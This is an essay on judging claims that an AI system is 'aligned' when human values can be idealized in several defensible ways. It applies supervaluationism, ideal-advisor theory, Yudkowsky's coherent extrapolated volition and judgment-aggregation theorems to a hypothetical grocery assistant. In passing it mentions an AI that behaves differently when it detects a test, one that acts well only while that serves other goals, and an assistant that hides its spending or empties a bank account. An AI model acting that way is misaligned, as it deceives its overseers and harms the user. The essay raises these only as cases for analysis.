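# Supervaluation and AI alignment: calling a system aligned when human values can be idealized in many ways

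## Idealized values and why "aligned" may lack a single standard

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act in accordance with what people intend or value. The word "aligned" does not specify what a system should be aligned with. Some people judge a system by comparing its conduct with a written document. Others use a more ambitious standard and compare it with what people would value if they knew more and had thought for longer. There are many sensible ways to idealize a person, that is, to make them better informed and more reflective, and the idealized versions may disagree. Supervaluationism, a theory about vague words, suggests that a claim of alignment is true if it holds on every defensible idealization, false if it fails on every one, and neither true nor false if it holds on some and fails on others.

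Alignment researchers often leave the standard for alignment unstated. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on value alignment and finds that most never define values and rely heavily on "preferences" as a stand-in.

A written specification is the easier standard to apply. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes how it wants them to behave in a document called Claude's constitution. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model and its tests at release, Anthropic scored the model on adherence to that document. Judges may disagree about what a clause means or doubt that the tests covered enough situations, but they can all refer to the same text.

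Anthropic's headline verdict on alignment uses neither standard. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", citing its *Risk Report* (2026) from the month before for the reasoning. That rating is about how likely a disaster is. The report's argument includes separate claims that expected harm from *known* misalignment is low and that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. So a model could be misaligned in ways Anthropic knows about and still be rated "low". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the card for a newer model, tentatively accepted "low" for that model too. The rating may well be right, and it is useful, but it leaves open whether the model does what people would want on reflection.

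### What a better-informed person would want

The case for looking past people's actual wants is that those wants don't always match what is good for them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart but does not know that they are incompatible. Getting what she wants would do her no good. He also imagines someone who would love pineapple but has never tasted it and so has no desire for it. Eating pineapple would be good for this person despite the lack of desire.

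Ideal-advisor theories explain what is good for a person, or what is right, by what a suitably improved judge would want or approve. Roderick Firth worked out a moral version in 1952: an act is right if an observer who knew all the facts, pictured them vividly and had no stake in the matter would approve of it. Richard Brandt counted a person's desires as rational if they survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton asked what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual, less informed person to want. Brandt's and Railton's tests can give different results, because a fully informed person may not need what the less informed person needs. For example, a traveler who knows every road has no use for a map, but he may want his lost counterpart to buy one.

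Sobel calls the common core the full information account. On this account, what is good for a person is determined by the preferences she would form, starting from who she actually is, if she had accurate information about the world and about what each option would be like. Usually only some of those preferences count.

David Enoch objected in 2005 that people who think desires create value have no justification for improving those desires first. As Sobel reports it, Enoch compares this to charging a watch's battery, which makes sense because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and the battery would not matter. Enoch thinks improving someone's desires likewise makes sense only if there is already a right answer for the desires to track. Sobel replies that the improvements are simply meant to let the person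 respond to the options as they really are. Ice cream testers, for example, rinse their palates between flavors and vary the tasting order without any prior view about which flavor should win.

Which view is right matters when judging an alignment claim. If there is an independent truth about what is good for a person, then when two idealizations disagree, at least one is wrong. If Sobel is right, an idealization is good to the extent that it gives the person an accurate understanding of her options. It seems possible for two idealizations to do this equally well and still reach different conclusions, in which case there would be no further fact for either to get wrong.

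### The same education in a different order

Suppose Ruth has an AI assistant that buys her groceries, and its maker claims that it acts on what Ruth would value after reflection. Ruth has never thought much about whether it is wrong to kill animals for food. In one version of that reflection, she first spends six months on a sheep farm, where she gets to know the family and learns what careful husbandry involves. She then reads philosophers who argue against killing animals, takes their arguments as complaints about bad farms, and concludes that there is nothing wrong with eating lamb from a good one. In the other version, she reads the philosophers first, and they have half persuaded her by the time she reaches the farm. She likes the family just as much, but what she sees on the day the truck comes for the lambs convinces her that killing animals for food is wrong.

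Both versions involve the same books, people and number of months. Ruth has no false beliefs about sheep in either version. Now the assistant orders lamb.

Sobel's tasters can deal with order effects by drinking water to remove the last flavor, but Ruth cannot undo the effect of a friendship or an argument. There is an equally good case for putting reading first, to guard against sentiment, and for putting acquaintance first, to guard against theory. If both Ruths had another ten years, they might come to agree. Their disagreement would then have been an effect of stopping too early, and the original claim would have an ordinary answer. But nobody has run such a process on anybody, so there is no evidence that reflection generally converges, and when to stop is one more choice about how to idealize her. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has pressed the general difficulty of grounding such choices.

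### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known attempt to build an AI around idealized values ran into the same problem. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should start by working out what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together.

Yudkowsky introduces the idea with a man named Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but his "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, and hardly anyone would hesitate to infer the second from the first. It is harder to say what Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, would want the code of an AI to look like. He would need years of education before he could have a view, and Yudkowsky concedes that different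 possible future Freds would probably write different AIs.

Yudkowsky has three rough measures of how badly an extrapolation can go. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the present-day person. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when Fred would not want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't get one. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is, as when there is a 30% chance that Fred will want a banana tomorrow. Ruth's case is close to spread, but Yudkowsky's spread concerns one process with several possible outcomes, whereas Ruth's two educations are separate processes, each of which could have a definite outcome.

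*Coherence* is strong agreement among many people's extrapolated volitions, provided those volitions have little spread or muddle on the point at issue and no strong disagreement offsets them. The AI should act where there is coherence, and it needs less agreement to prevent something than to steer the world toward a specific outcome. It should leave options open where humanity's course is still unpredictable. If spread and muddle grow too large, it should leave the question pending rather than guess, and either call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in an orderly way. In a later remark on the Alignment Forum's page on *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky stresses that he never assumed an extrapolated volition would be coherent; the AI "should only act on the coherent parts".

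This is the closest precedent for a rule that demands agreement across idealizations, but it does not require unanimity. Yudkowsky weighs volitions against each other, so a weak and muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. Under supervaluation, a claim is not true if even one admissible idealization conflicts with it, however weak the conflict. Yudkowsky also compares different people, whereas Ruth's problem arises within one person, and he was writing instructions for a machine rather than explaining when a sentence is true.

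Within two days of first writing the essay, Yudkowsky had taken the rules about coherence out of the core of the design, partly because they might demand "unrealistic unanimity" before the system could improve on its programmers' first attempt. This worry has less force against a rule that only determines whether to call a claim true, because declining to do so doesn't stop anyone from redesigning the system.

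Yudkowsky saw that different reasonable definitions of volition, once they began revising themselves, might settle at different stable endpoints or at much the same one. He did not mind which, so long as the endpoint was a nice place to live. That attitude may be reasonable for a designer, but it does not help someone judging whether a system is aligned, because the system may match one endpoint and miss another.

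### Vague words

A term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes cases that only look borderline from those that stay open even after all the facts are known. A boy may look borderline obese, but his mother can often settle the matter by calculating his body mass index. No measurement would settle whether cutting one head off a two-headed man counts as decapitating him. Such cases are to be expected in unfamiliar situations, where speakers have never needed a rule and so have never developed one. "What Ruth would value on reflection" seems to be vague in this way, since nobody who uses the phrase has had to decide whether the farm comes before the books.

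The traditional puzzle about vague words concerns a heap of sand. Its premises are that a million grains make a heap and that removing one grain from a heap leaves a heap. Applying the second premise 999,999 times leads to the conclusion that one grain is a heap. The reasoning is valid and the conclusion is absurd, so the second premise seems to be the one to reject. But in standard logic, rejecting it means accepting that some exact number of grains makes a heap and one fewer does not. Most people find this about as hard to believe as the absurd conclusion.

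Supervaluationists have an answer to the puzzle. Bas van Fraassen devised their technique for sentences containing names that refer to nothing. Kit Fine applied it to vagueness in a 1975 paper, which *Supervaluationism without Gaps* (2013) singles out as an early and thorough exposition.

The ordinary use of the word "bald" doesn't fix how many hairs a bald man can have. Someone could draw the line at 5,000 or 20,000 without misusing the word, and each such way of making it fully precise is a precisification. A line at 90,000 would be a misuse, since it would count men with nearly full heads of hair as bald. A man with no hair is bald wherever one reasonably draws the line, so "he is bald" is super-true of him. The sentence is super-false of a man with 100,000 hairs. A man with 12,000 is bald on some reasonable lines but not on others, and supervaluationists conclude that the sentence is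 neither true nor false of him.

Supervaluationists treat the heap the same way. Every sharpening of "heap" has some point at which a single grain makes the difference, so the premise that one grain never matters is super-false. Yet no particular grain makes the difference on all the sharpenings. Critics find this a little slippery because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, the supervaluationist asserts that there is a threshold and then adds that of course he does not mean there is *really* a sharp one.

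For a claim about reflective values, idealizations take the place of precisifications. Suppose only two idealizations of Ruth are relevant, and both would object to an assistant that concealed its spending from her. Then the claim that such an assistant is aligned with her reflective values is super-false, and we can say so without choosing between the idealizations. The claim that the assistant is aligned with those values in ordering the lamb is true on one idealization and false on the other.

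No published work appears to state this semantics for the word "aligned", though its parts are not new. The treatment of vague sentences comes from van Fraassen, Fine and their successors, the idealizations come from ideal-advisor theory, and the idea that extrapolated wishes count where they agree comes from Yudkowsky. The new step is to use idealizations in place of precisifications, and arguments for the parts do not automatically support the combination.

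### Ambiguity and ignorance

The substitution would be a mistake if the only trouble with "aligned" were ambiguity. "Child" can mean someone's offspring or a young person, and a speaker can clear that up by saying which she meant, but she cannot make the word literally mean anyone under eighteen just by intending it. "Aligned" can likewise mean conforming to a document or conforming to reflective values, and a developer should say which is meant. But a developer who says "what Ruth would value on reflection" cannot, just by intending it, make those words mean what Ruth would value if she had read the books first. The developer may stipulate that meaning, as long as everyone understands that the claim is then about something else.

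Learning that a word has a second meaning should also affect one's confidence differently from learning that a case is borderline. Someone who learns that "bachelor" can mean a male seal has no reason to take back the statement that all bachelors are men. But someone who has called a ferry seaworthy should reconsider after learning that it is a borderline case. A developer who learns that Ruth's reflective values split likewise has a reason to take back the claim that the system is aligned.

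Supervaluationists themselves have blurred this line. Fine, and especially David Lewis, described vagueness as a kind of massive ambiguity among many precise, closely similar concepts. Michael Tye objected that if a sentence is true on every disambiguation, it follows only that it *would* have been true had someone disambiguated it. The objection applies equally to idealizations, so anyone who accepts it should hesitate to call a claim "true" because the idealizations agree on it, though the agreement would still be worth reporting.

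Epistemicists, such as Timothy Williamson, hold that vagueness is a form of ignorance: there is an exact number of grains at which a heap stops being a heap, but people cannot find out what it is. In Ruth's case, this would mean that one idealization is correct, that the claim about the lamb is therefore true or false, and that the judge should assign it a probability. It is hard to see what could make one order of reading correct if neither Ruth's character nor the use of the phrase does. But people say much the same about heaps, and epistemicists reply that people who say this overestimate how far meaning depends on anyone's decisions. The semantics for "aligned" assumes, but does not prove, that epistemicists are wrong about this case.

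In practice, most of a judge's uncertainty will be ordinary ignorance. Nobody knows what either Ruth would conclude or how the assistant will behave in untested circumstances, and supervaluation doesn't help with either question. The philosopher Israel Scheffler thought that people declare questions unanswerable far too readily. A snake's tail, for example, begins where its ribs end, though the question of where it begins can sound unanswerable. A judge who hasn't tried to work out what the idealizations recommend can't yet say that they disagree.

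## Stating the claim and requiring agreement across idealizations

Even if a judge knew in full what Ruth would value after visiting the farm first and reading the philosophers second, the judge couldn't say whether the grocery assistant is aligned with those values without knowing how closely it has to follow them. No real assistant would find the best lamb at the lowest price every week for years, and overpaying for carrots once is not enough to make one misaligned.

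The definition therefore needs a tolerance. Let U_i(s) be how good it is, by the values of idealization i, for system s to handle its tasks the way it does. A policy is a complete rule for what to do in every situation that might come up, and p stands for any policy the system could have followed. The shortfall of s on i is

L_i(s) = max_p U_i(p) − U_i(s),

which is the value of the best available policy minus the value of what s actually does. The system is aligned on i if L_i(s) is at most ε, a tolerance that the developer states in advance.

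*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) defines alignment this way for robots. Its aim is a short test, like a driving test, that a person could give any robot to find out whether it shares her values. Under its definition, a policy is ε-value aligned with a person's reward function (a score for each state of the world) if, from every state, the policy's expected reward is within ε of the best achievable. Alignment is exact when ε is zero. The paper takes one reward function as the ground truth, so anyone judging a system against idealized values has to repeat the test for each idealization.

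Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, use a definition of the same form for an AI that makes decisions for a whole society. They prove that a policy within any chosen tolerance exists if the model of society is accurate enough, though halving the tolerance cuts the permitted model error, by their measure, to a quarter. Checking whether a given system meets such a definition is a separate problem. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, shows under stated assumptions that a finite set of behavioral tests can't by itself establish alignment if a system may behave differently when it detects a test.

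### What the developer has to specify

Other choices besides the tolerance can change the verdict. Brown and colleagues require the shortfall to stay within ε from every starting state. A developer could instead average over ordinary weeks, and then an assistant that shops well for years but once empties Ruth's bank account might pass, because one bad week barely changes the average. The claim should state which situations it covers and whether the tolerance applies to their average or to the worst one.

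It should also state which policies count as available. If p ranges only over policies that today's technology could run, a clumsy assistant may have a small shortfall because nothing better exists. If p ranges over everything a perfectly informed shopper could do, every assistant fails, mostly because it lacks knowledge, so "aligned" becomes a measure of competence.

The number ε also means nothing without a scale. Doubling every value of U_i leaves the idealized Ruth's preferences unchanged but doubles the shortfall. One way to fix the scale is to set, for each idealization, the value of an assistant that does nothing to 0 and the value of the best available policy to 1. An ε of 0.05 then allows the assistant to lose up to a twentieth of the possible benefit.

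A bigger choice is whether "aligned" describes what a system does or what it is trying to do. The shortfall measures what the system does. People who worry about how AI systems will act in unfamiliar situations often care more about goals, since a system with the wrong goals may behave well only while good behavior serves those goals.

Good conduct doesn't require identical goals, however. Brown and colleagues point out that infinitely many reward functions lead to the same best policy, so a difference between a robot's reward function and a person's doesn't show that the robot is misaligned. For a robot that always maximizes its own reward, they ask instead whether every policy that is best by its reward function is also best by the person's. The test has to cover every such policy because, if a robot's reward is zero everywhere, all policies are equally good by its reward function, including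 the ones the person wants, and the robot might do anything.

### Why exact goal-matching fails

Suppose a developer takes the strictest view of goals and counts a system as aligned on an idealization i only if its utility function is exactly U_i. If two admissible idealizations i and j have different utility functions, then "the system is aligned" cannot be super-true of any system with a single utility function u, because u would have to equal both U_i and U_j. This follows from the definitions alone, so building the system better would not change it.

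Treating utility functions as the same whenever they rank all options alike doesn't help, because no single u can match both i and j if they rank even one pair of options differently. In Ruth's case, an assistant with exactly the values of the Ruth who went to the farm first is wrong about lamb according to the Ruth who read first, and vice versa.

If the system's goals need only lie within a distance ε of each idealization's goals, one system can satisfy two different idealizations i and j, but only when their goals lie within 2ε of each other.

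A tolerance on conduct can give much more. The Ruth who went to the farm first sees nothing wrong with eating lamb, but she may not much mind going without it. An assistant that never buys lamb could then have a small shortfall on both idealizations, even though they disagree about whether eating lamb is wrong, and the claim that it is aligned would be super-true. An assistant that buys lamb every week would pass on one idealization and probably fail on the other.

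The developer could also require agreement only on the comparisons that all admissible idealizations share. Both Ruths prefer an assistant that reports its spending to one that hides it, so the system's goals must rank those two options the same way. Where the Ruths disagree, its goals may rank the options either way. When there are finitely many idealizations, some goals always meet this requirement. For example, the average of their utility functions ranks one option above another whenever all of them do. But this test is much weaker, because a system that wants to serve lamb every day can pass if one Ruth prefers that to the alternatives, however much the other hates it.

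### The rule, and the case for taking a vote instead

Under the supervaluationist rule and the conduct definition of "aligned on i", the claim that s is aligned is true if L_i(s) is at most ε for every admissible i, false if L_i(s) exceeds ε for every admissible i, and neither true nor false otherwise.

Varzi (2007), in *Supervaluationism and Its Logics*, points out that ordinary methods are enough to give a sentence a truth-value on each precisification, so the remaining step is to compare those values. Choosing which idealizations are admissible is a separate and harder task, but there must be at least one. If there were none, every claim would be both super-true and super-false, since no admissible idealization would make it false or true.

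The rule holds developers and critics to the same standard. A developer can truly say that a system is aligned only if it passes on every admissible idealization, and a critic can truly say that it isn't aligned only if it fails on all of them.

Requiring unanimity may seem extreme, and an obvious alternative is to take a vote. *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* (List, Egré and Dietrich, 2026) compares voting and several other rules using judgment aggregation, the theory of how to combine many yes-or-no judgments into one set. One of its examples applies directly to alignment. Suppose that "aligned" means being honest enough and leaving people enough control, and that there are three admissible idealizations. The table shows the verdict under each idealization and the overall verdict under five rules.

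| | Honest enough | Leaves people enough control | Both | Honest enough or not honest enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idealization 1 | true | true | true | true |
| Idealization 2 | true | false | false | true |
| Idealization 3 | false | true | false | true |
| Majority | true | true | false | true |
| Only idealization 1 counts | true | true | true | true |
| Supervaluationism | neither | neither | neither | true |
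| Subvaluationism | true and false | true and false | true and false | true |
| Strong Kleene | neither | neither | neither | neither |

Under majority rule, it counts as true that the system is honest enough and true that it leaves people enough control, but false that it does both. A developer who followed this rule could report the two claims separately, and a reader who combined them would then believe something the rule counts as false.

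Requiring a larger share of idealizations to agree helps less than one might hope. According to List and colleagues, any quota above (k − 1)/k prevents contradiction, where k is the number of sentences in the largest group that can't all be true together but becomes consistent when any one sentence is dropped. Among the claims about honesty, control and both together, one such group is "honest enough", "leaves people enough control" and "not both", so k is 3 and any quota above two-thirds is enough. Three supermajorities that large must share at least one idealization. If the overall verdict contained a contradiction, that idealization would contain it too, but each idealization is consistent.

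Verdicts can be consistent without being usable, though. With ten idealizations and a quota of seven, the system might be honest enough on seven, leave enough control on seven, and do both on only four. Each half would then count as true, but the whole would get no verdict. If "aligned" had ten parts instead of two, the quota would have to exceed ten-elevenths, about 91%, just to keep the verdicts consistent. Only a quota of 100%, which is supervaluationism, guarantees that readers can combine what a developer tells them.

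Counting also assumes there is a natural way to count idealizations. Ruth might visit the farm for six months, or for six months and a day. If a developer lists these as two idealizations, the farm visit counts twice, and a developer could produce a majority for almost anything by adding enough near-copies. Under a unanimity rule, adding a copy that gives the same verdicts as the original doesn't change the result.

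Subvaluationism makes a claim true if it holds on at least one idealization and false if it fails on at least one. In the table, "honest enough" is both true and false. Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, suggests that the disagreement between supervaluationists and subvaluationists may be purely verbal, since what supervaluationists call true is what subvaluationists call true and not false. He still prefers the supervaluationist's notion because it fits how people ordinarily make assertions. This fit seems especially important for public claims. Under subvaluationism, a developer could truthfully advertise a system as aligned without mentioning that "not aligned" is also true. A judge who hears the advertisement learns only that the system passes on some defensible idealization.

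The Strong Kleene approach gives simple claims the same status as supervaluationism does, but it works out the status of a compound claim from the status of its parts. "Honest enough or not honest enough" is therefore neither true nor false when "honest enough" is neither. Some philosophers, including Michael Tye, find this more natural than saying, as supervaluationism does, that an "or" sentence can be true when neither half is. Kit Fine objects that the approach loses logical connections between the parts.

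### The conditions that only unanimity meets

List and colleagues also ask which rules meet some modest-looking conditions. Put in terms of idealizations, there are five:

- The rule gives a result for every possible combination of verdicts, as long as the verdicts on each idealization obey ordinary logic (unrestricted domain).
- Whatever follows logically from true claims is true (consequence-closed truth).
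- If the idealizations agree about every claim, their shared verdicts are the overall verdicts (global unanimity preservation).
- Whether a claim is true overall depends only on which idealizations it holds on, and not on the verdicts about other claims (sentence-wise independence).
- Every idealization could make a difference to the overall verdict in some circumstances (sensitivity).

Their Theorem 1 states that supervaluationism is the only rule that meets all five.

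The table contains the main step of the proof. Sentence-wise independence means that whether a claim is true overall depends only on the group of idealizations on which it holds. A group is *winning* for a claim if the claim is true overall whenever it holds on exactly the members of that group. List and colleagues show that the same groups must be winning for every claim, because otherwise some consequence of true claims could fail to be true. They also show that adding members to a winning group leaves it winning.

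Suppose that idealizations 1 and 2 form a winning group and that 1 and 3 do as well. In the table, "honest enough" and "leaves people enough control" are then both true overall. Their conjunction follows from them, so it must be true overall too. But the conjunction holds only on idealization 1, so idealization 1 must be a winning group by itself. In general, the overlap of two winning groups is a winning group.

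If there are finitely many idealizations, repeatedly taking the overlap of winning groups gives a smallest winning group. This group can't be empty, because a claim that fails on every idealization is never true overall. A claim is therefore true overall exactly when it holds on every idealization in the smallest group. An idealization outside the group would never affect whether a claim is true overall, which would violate sensitivity, so the group must contain every idealization.

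Theorem 2 replaces consequence-closed truth with its mirror image. Roughly, if "honest enough" and "leaves people enough control" are both untrue, then "honest enough or leaves people enough control" must be untrue too. Subvaluationism is then the only rule left. Subvaluationists have to give up combining true claims with "and", while supervaluationists have to accept that an "or" claim can be true when neither half is. Supervaluationism seems the better fit for safety reports, because their readers mostly combine assurances with "and".

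Theorem 3 also requires every claim to be either true or false, but not both. No rule meets this requirement along with the other conditions, because supervaluationism makes some claims neither true nor false and subvaluationism makes some claims both. Theorem 4 keeps this requirement but drops sensitivity, and the only rules left are those on which a single idealization determines whether each claim is true or false. This is because, as the proof above shows, if the smallest winning group had two members, a claim that held on one and failed on the other would be neither true nor false.

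Fine had argued much earlier, on different grounds, that super-truth is the only account that meets a set of reasonable conditions. One condition is that a claim with a definite truth-value keeps it when someone makes the language more precise. The argument carries over to idealizations if making the language more precise means ruling out some idealizations that had been admissible, since a claim that holds on all the original idealizations also holds on all that remain. If it meant letting the person reflect for longer, the condition would be implausible, because people change their minds when they reflect.

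### Do the conditions suit idealizations?

Unrestricted domain looks too strong at first. All of Ruth's idealizations start from the same woman and the same facts, so many combinations of verdicts will never come up. If the disagreements that do come up have a simple enough pattern, majority rule stops misbehaving. List and colleagues give the case in which one can arrange the perspectives in a line so that, for every claim, those on which it holds are all at one end. With an odd number of perspectives, the majority's verdicts are then the same as those of the perspective in the middle, and so they are consistent. (Majority rule is also safe if every minimal contradiction includes two sentences that hold together on no perspective.)

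The three idealizations in the table can't form such a line. "Both" holds only on idealization 1, so that idealization would have to be at one end. Idealizations 2 and 3 would then each have to be immediately next to it. A line is more plausible when the idealizations differ only about where to draw one boundary, such as how much the assistant may spend without asking. Ruth's two educations might change several of her values at once, and List and colleagues see no reason to expect a single line in such complicated cases.

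There is also a practical reason to keep unrestricted domain. Nobody knows in advance what the idealizations will recommend, so a judge needs a rule that works for any set of recommendations. A developer who chooses the rule after seeing the recommendations can pick the one that makes its system look most aligned.

List and colleagues also prove a version of their result for a single fixed set of verdicts, which is relevant to the possible objection that a theory of truth has to handle only the verdicts that the idealizations actually give. This version replaces independence with a stronger assumption, that two claims which hold on exactly the same idealizations must have the same overall status, whatever they are about. That rules out requiring less agreement for warnings than for reassurances. Yudkowsky's extrapolating AI had a somewhat similar rule, which required less agreement to prevent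 something than to bring something about. His asymmetry makes sense as advice about how to act, and a supervaluationist can accept it as such without also requiring less agreement for "dangerous" to count as true than for "safe".

Sentence-wise independence is more controversial, and giving it up allows many more rules. List and colleagues describe several. One is to take a majority vote on honesty and control separately and deduce the rest. In the table, this makes "both" true, although it holds on only one of the three idealizations. Another is to take the claims in order of priority, voting on each unless earlier results already settle it. If "both" comes first and honesty second, "both" is false and honesty is true, so "leaves people enough control" has to be false, although it holds on two of the three idealizations. If control comes second and honesty third, control is true and honesty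 is false. A third rule is to choose the consistent set of verdicts that departs least from the verdicts on the three idealizations. Three sets tie when departures are counted on honesty, control and "both".

These rules may be sensible for a committee that has to decide something by a deadline. For a published claim, however, they can make the verdict on honesty depend on which other claims the developer chose to assess and in what order. Assessing each claim independently prevents this, but it also means ignoring evidence that an idealization has gone badly wrong elsewhere, for example by endorsing cruelty for its own sake. Such evidence is instead a reason to ask whether the idealization belongs in the set.

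Sensitivity is the condition most open to doubt. If it is dropped and the other four are kept, a developer can list many idealizations but consult only a few. It would be more honest for the developer to call the idealizations it ignores inadmissible and say why. Still, some cases make sensitivity look too demanding. Suppose Ruth could reflect for one year, two years, and so on without end, and each stopping point counts as an idealization. A natural rule would make a claim true if it holds at all but finitely many stopping points, that is, if Ruth eventually settles on it for good.

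This rule meets the first four conditions but fails sensitivity, because changing the verdict at any one stopping point never changes the result. List and colleagues prove that Theorem 1 still holds with infinitely many perspectives, so sensitivity alone excludes this rule. Yet it seems right that Ruth's opinion in year 3 shouldn't block a claim she accepts from year 10 onward. It is probably better to treat the whole course of reflection as one idealization, whose result is the values she eventually reaches, and to require agreement among different courses.

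Dropping global unanimity preservation would mainly admit rules that fix the verdict regardless of what the idealizations recommend, and nobody assessing alignment would want those.

### One correct idealization, or a probability for each

Epistemicists, who would say that one idealization is correct even if nobody knows which, reject the gaps. List and colleagues see theirs as the position that Theorem 4 describes, on which one perspective settles every question. The theorem doesn't show that epistemicists are right, or which idealization would be the correct one. It shows what someone takes on who insists that every alignment claim is true or false while accepting the other three conditions, at least when the idealizations are finite in number. (With infinitely many, there can be rules that leave no gaps and yet give no single idealization control.)

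For a judge, epistemicism and supervaluationism differ in practice only when the idealizations disagree. If a claim holds on every idealization on her list, and the correct one is among them, an epistemicist can accept the claim without knowing which idealization is correct. If the claim holds on only one of two idealizations that she thinks equally likely to be correct, she should give it a probability of one half, whereas a supervaluationist says there is no fact for that probability to be about.

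Some alignment researchers, however, prefer to work with probabilities throughout. Duffey (2026), in *Admissibility Alignment*, proposes simulating many possible futures, each with a randomly drawn state of the world and set of values for judging the outcome. A policy may run only if it stays within limits on the estimated chance of breaking a constraint and on the average loss in the worst cases. Policies that pass are then ranked by expected utility. (Duffey uses "admissible" for policies that pass, not for idealizations.) His example of uncertain values is an institution's preference weights, but one could also apply the method to idealizations by giving each a probability.

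This approach has an advantage over supervaluationism. Suppose a system is aligned on 999 of a thousand idealizations. The supervaluationist says the claim of alignment is neither true nor false, just as she would if the system were aligned on only one. Someone who weights the idealizations can tell these cases apart, and Duffey's limit on the worst losses would also give some protection against an unlikely idealization on which the system does terrible things.

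But a judge who is told that a system is "95% aligned" has to ask where the weights came from and what they measure. An epistemicist can treat them as the chances that each idealization is correct. If there is no correct idealization, the weights have to express something else, perhaps how much each idealization deserves to count, and then 95% isn't the chance that the system is aligned. Using a threshold to turn the weights into a yes-or-no verdict also brings back the problem with majorities. If the three idealizations in the table have equal weights, "honest enough" and "leaves people enough control" each get two-thirds and "both" gets one-third, so a 60% threshold would accept each claim separately but not the two together. Reporting the three numbers without a threshold avoids this.

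A single number can hide the disagreement that supervaluationism is meant to reveal. Duffey's simulations draw the state of the world and the values together, so a 5% chance of violating someone's values could arise in different ways. The system might have a 5% chance of a serious accident that every version of Ruth would condemn. Or it might work exactly as designed every time, while idealizations with 5% of the total weight condemn the design. More testing and better engineering might reduce the first risk, but they would not reduce the second.

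## Deciding which idealizations are admissible

Suppose a developer lists three idealizations of Ruth's values, and her grocery assistant is aligned on all three, so the claim that it is aligned is true. If a critic adds a fourth on which the assistant is not aligned, the claim becomes neither true nor false. Adding a hundred more like the fourth would not make the claim false, because the assistant would still be aligned on the first three. Enlarging the set of admissible idealizations can make a true or false claim neither true nor false, but it cannot make a claim true or false that wasn't already.

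Shrinking the set has the opposite effect. When only one idealization is left, every claim is either true or false. So if the idealizations disagree about a system, a developer can get the verdict "true" by discarding those on which it fails, and a critic can get "false" by discarding those on which it passes, without changing the system or the tolerance. Requiring unanimity is therefore only as good as the reasons for including or excluding idealizations.

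If the developer's and the critic's lists share even one idealization, they can't reach opposite verdicts, because the assistant would have to both pass and fail on the shared one. People who can't agree on a whole list can therefore still rule out opposite verdicts by agreeing on a single member.

### Full information

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, asks what could make one way of idealizing a person the right one. It might be the best procedure whatever the person thinks of it, or it might be right because of the attitudes she actually has or the attitudes she would have once idealized. He finds problems with all three answers.

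The question would be easy if people were like Clippy, an imaginary robot with a slot for its goal, in which its programmers have written "maximize paperclips". We could make Clippy better informed and then check that the goal in the slot hadn't changed. But idealizing Clippy would be almost pointless, since we could learn its values by reading the slot. Ruth has no such slot, only a tangle of habits, desires and opinions that the idealization is supposed to make coherent.

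The usual candidate for a privileged procedure is to give Ruth full information. This helps with mistakes about means. In Bernard Williams's example, a man wants to drink what is in his glass because he thinks it is gin, but it is petrol, and telling him so solves the problem. But more facts about sheep won't settle how much weight Ruth should give a friendship with a farmer against a philosopher's argument. As Carlsmith points out, people who think that facts alone can't determine what anyone should want for its own sake should not expect *all* the facts to do so either. Theorists often add that the idealized person should be calm, empathetic or vividly imaginative, but then they have to explain why calm judgments are better than heated ones, and that explanation will be a value judgment.

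It is also unclear whether Ruth should still take a person's advice once that person is fully informed. Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. Galaxy Joe can't explain why in terms ordinary Joe could follow, though he says it is a bit like happiness. Ordinary Joe could create a world of happy puppies instead, but galaxy Joe tells him that this would be a terrible mistake. Galaxy Joe may be right, but hardly anyone deciding whether to put down a dog would defer to a godlike being that had started out as the dog, and it isn't obvious why a human's case should be so different.

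Other philosophers doubt that a fully informed adviser is even possible. In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) asks how anyone could compare a religious life with a secular one when each would make her a different person, with different loves and hates. According to a review by Norlin (1995), Rosati argues that an adviser who could appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference. Rosati also argues that the adviser's wishes might not matter to the person she advises. A woman who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because a version of her who loved chocolate would want it.

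Sobel, who defends idealization against Enoch, himself raised similar difficulties in 1994. Someone who has had many first kisses can't find out what another would be like for a person who has never kissed anyone. A LessWrong post by crazy88 and a co-author describes a remedy Sobel considered, in which the adviser lives each possible life in turn, with amnesia in between, and gets all the memories back at the end. Sobel replied that remembering a life alongside all the others might be nothing like living it, and that the process might drive the adviser insane. She might also find her original life so poor by comparison that she thought her original self would be better off dead.

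These objections are strongest against an adviser who knows everything and never errs. Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, and that one who knew everything the person was *capable* of knowing might escape both of Rosati's objections. In *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of Sobel's argument, the writer Gwern objects that the argument requires a judge of lives who can't be wrong, which no moral theory can supply. Some theories require less. As Sobel notes, Williams required only that the person have no false beliefs, and David Lewis only that her powers of imagination be completely accurate.

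It may be impossible for Ruth to know everything. Requiring only that she know a lot makes idealized versions of her possible, but it also makes more of them admissible, so an alignment claim becomes harder to establish. She could spend her extra years on farming, nutrition or ethics, for example, and the weaker requirement doesn't specify which.

### Choosing a procedure without looking at the answer

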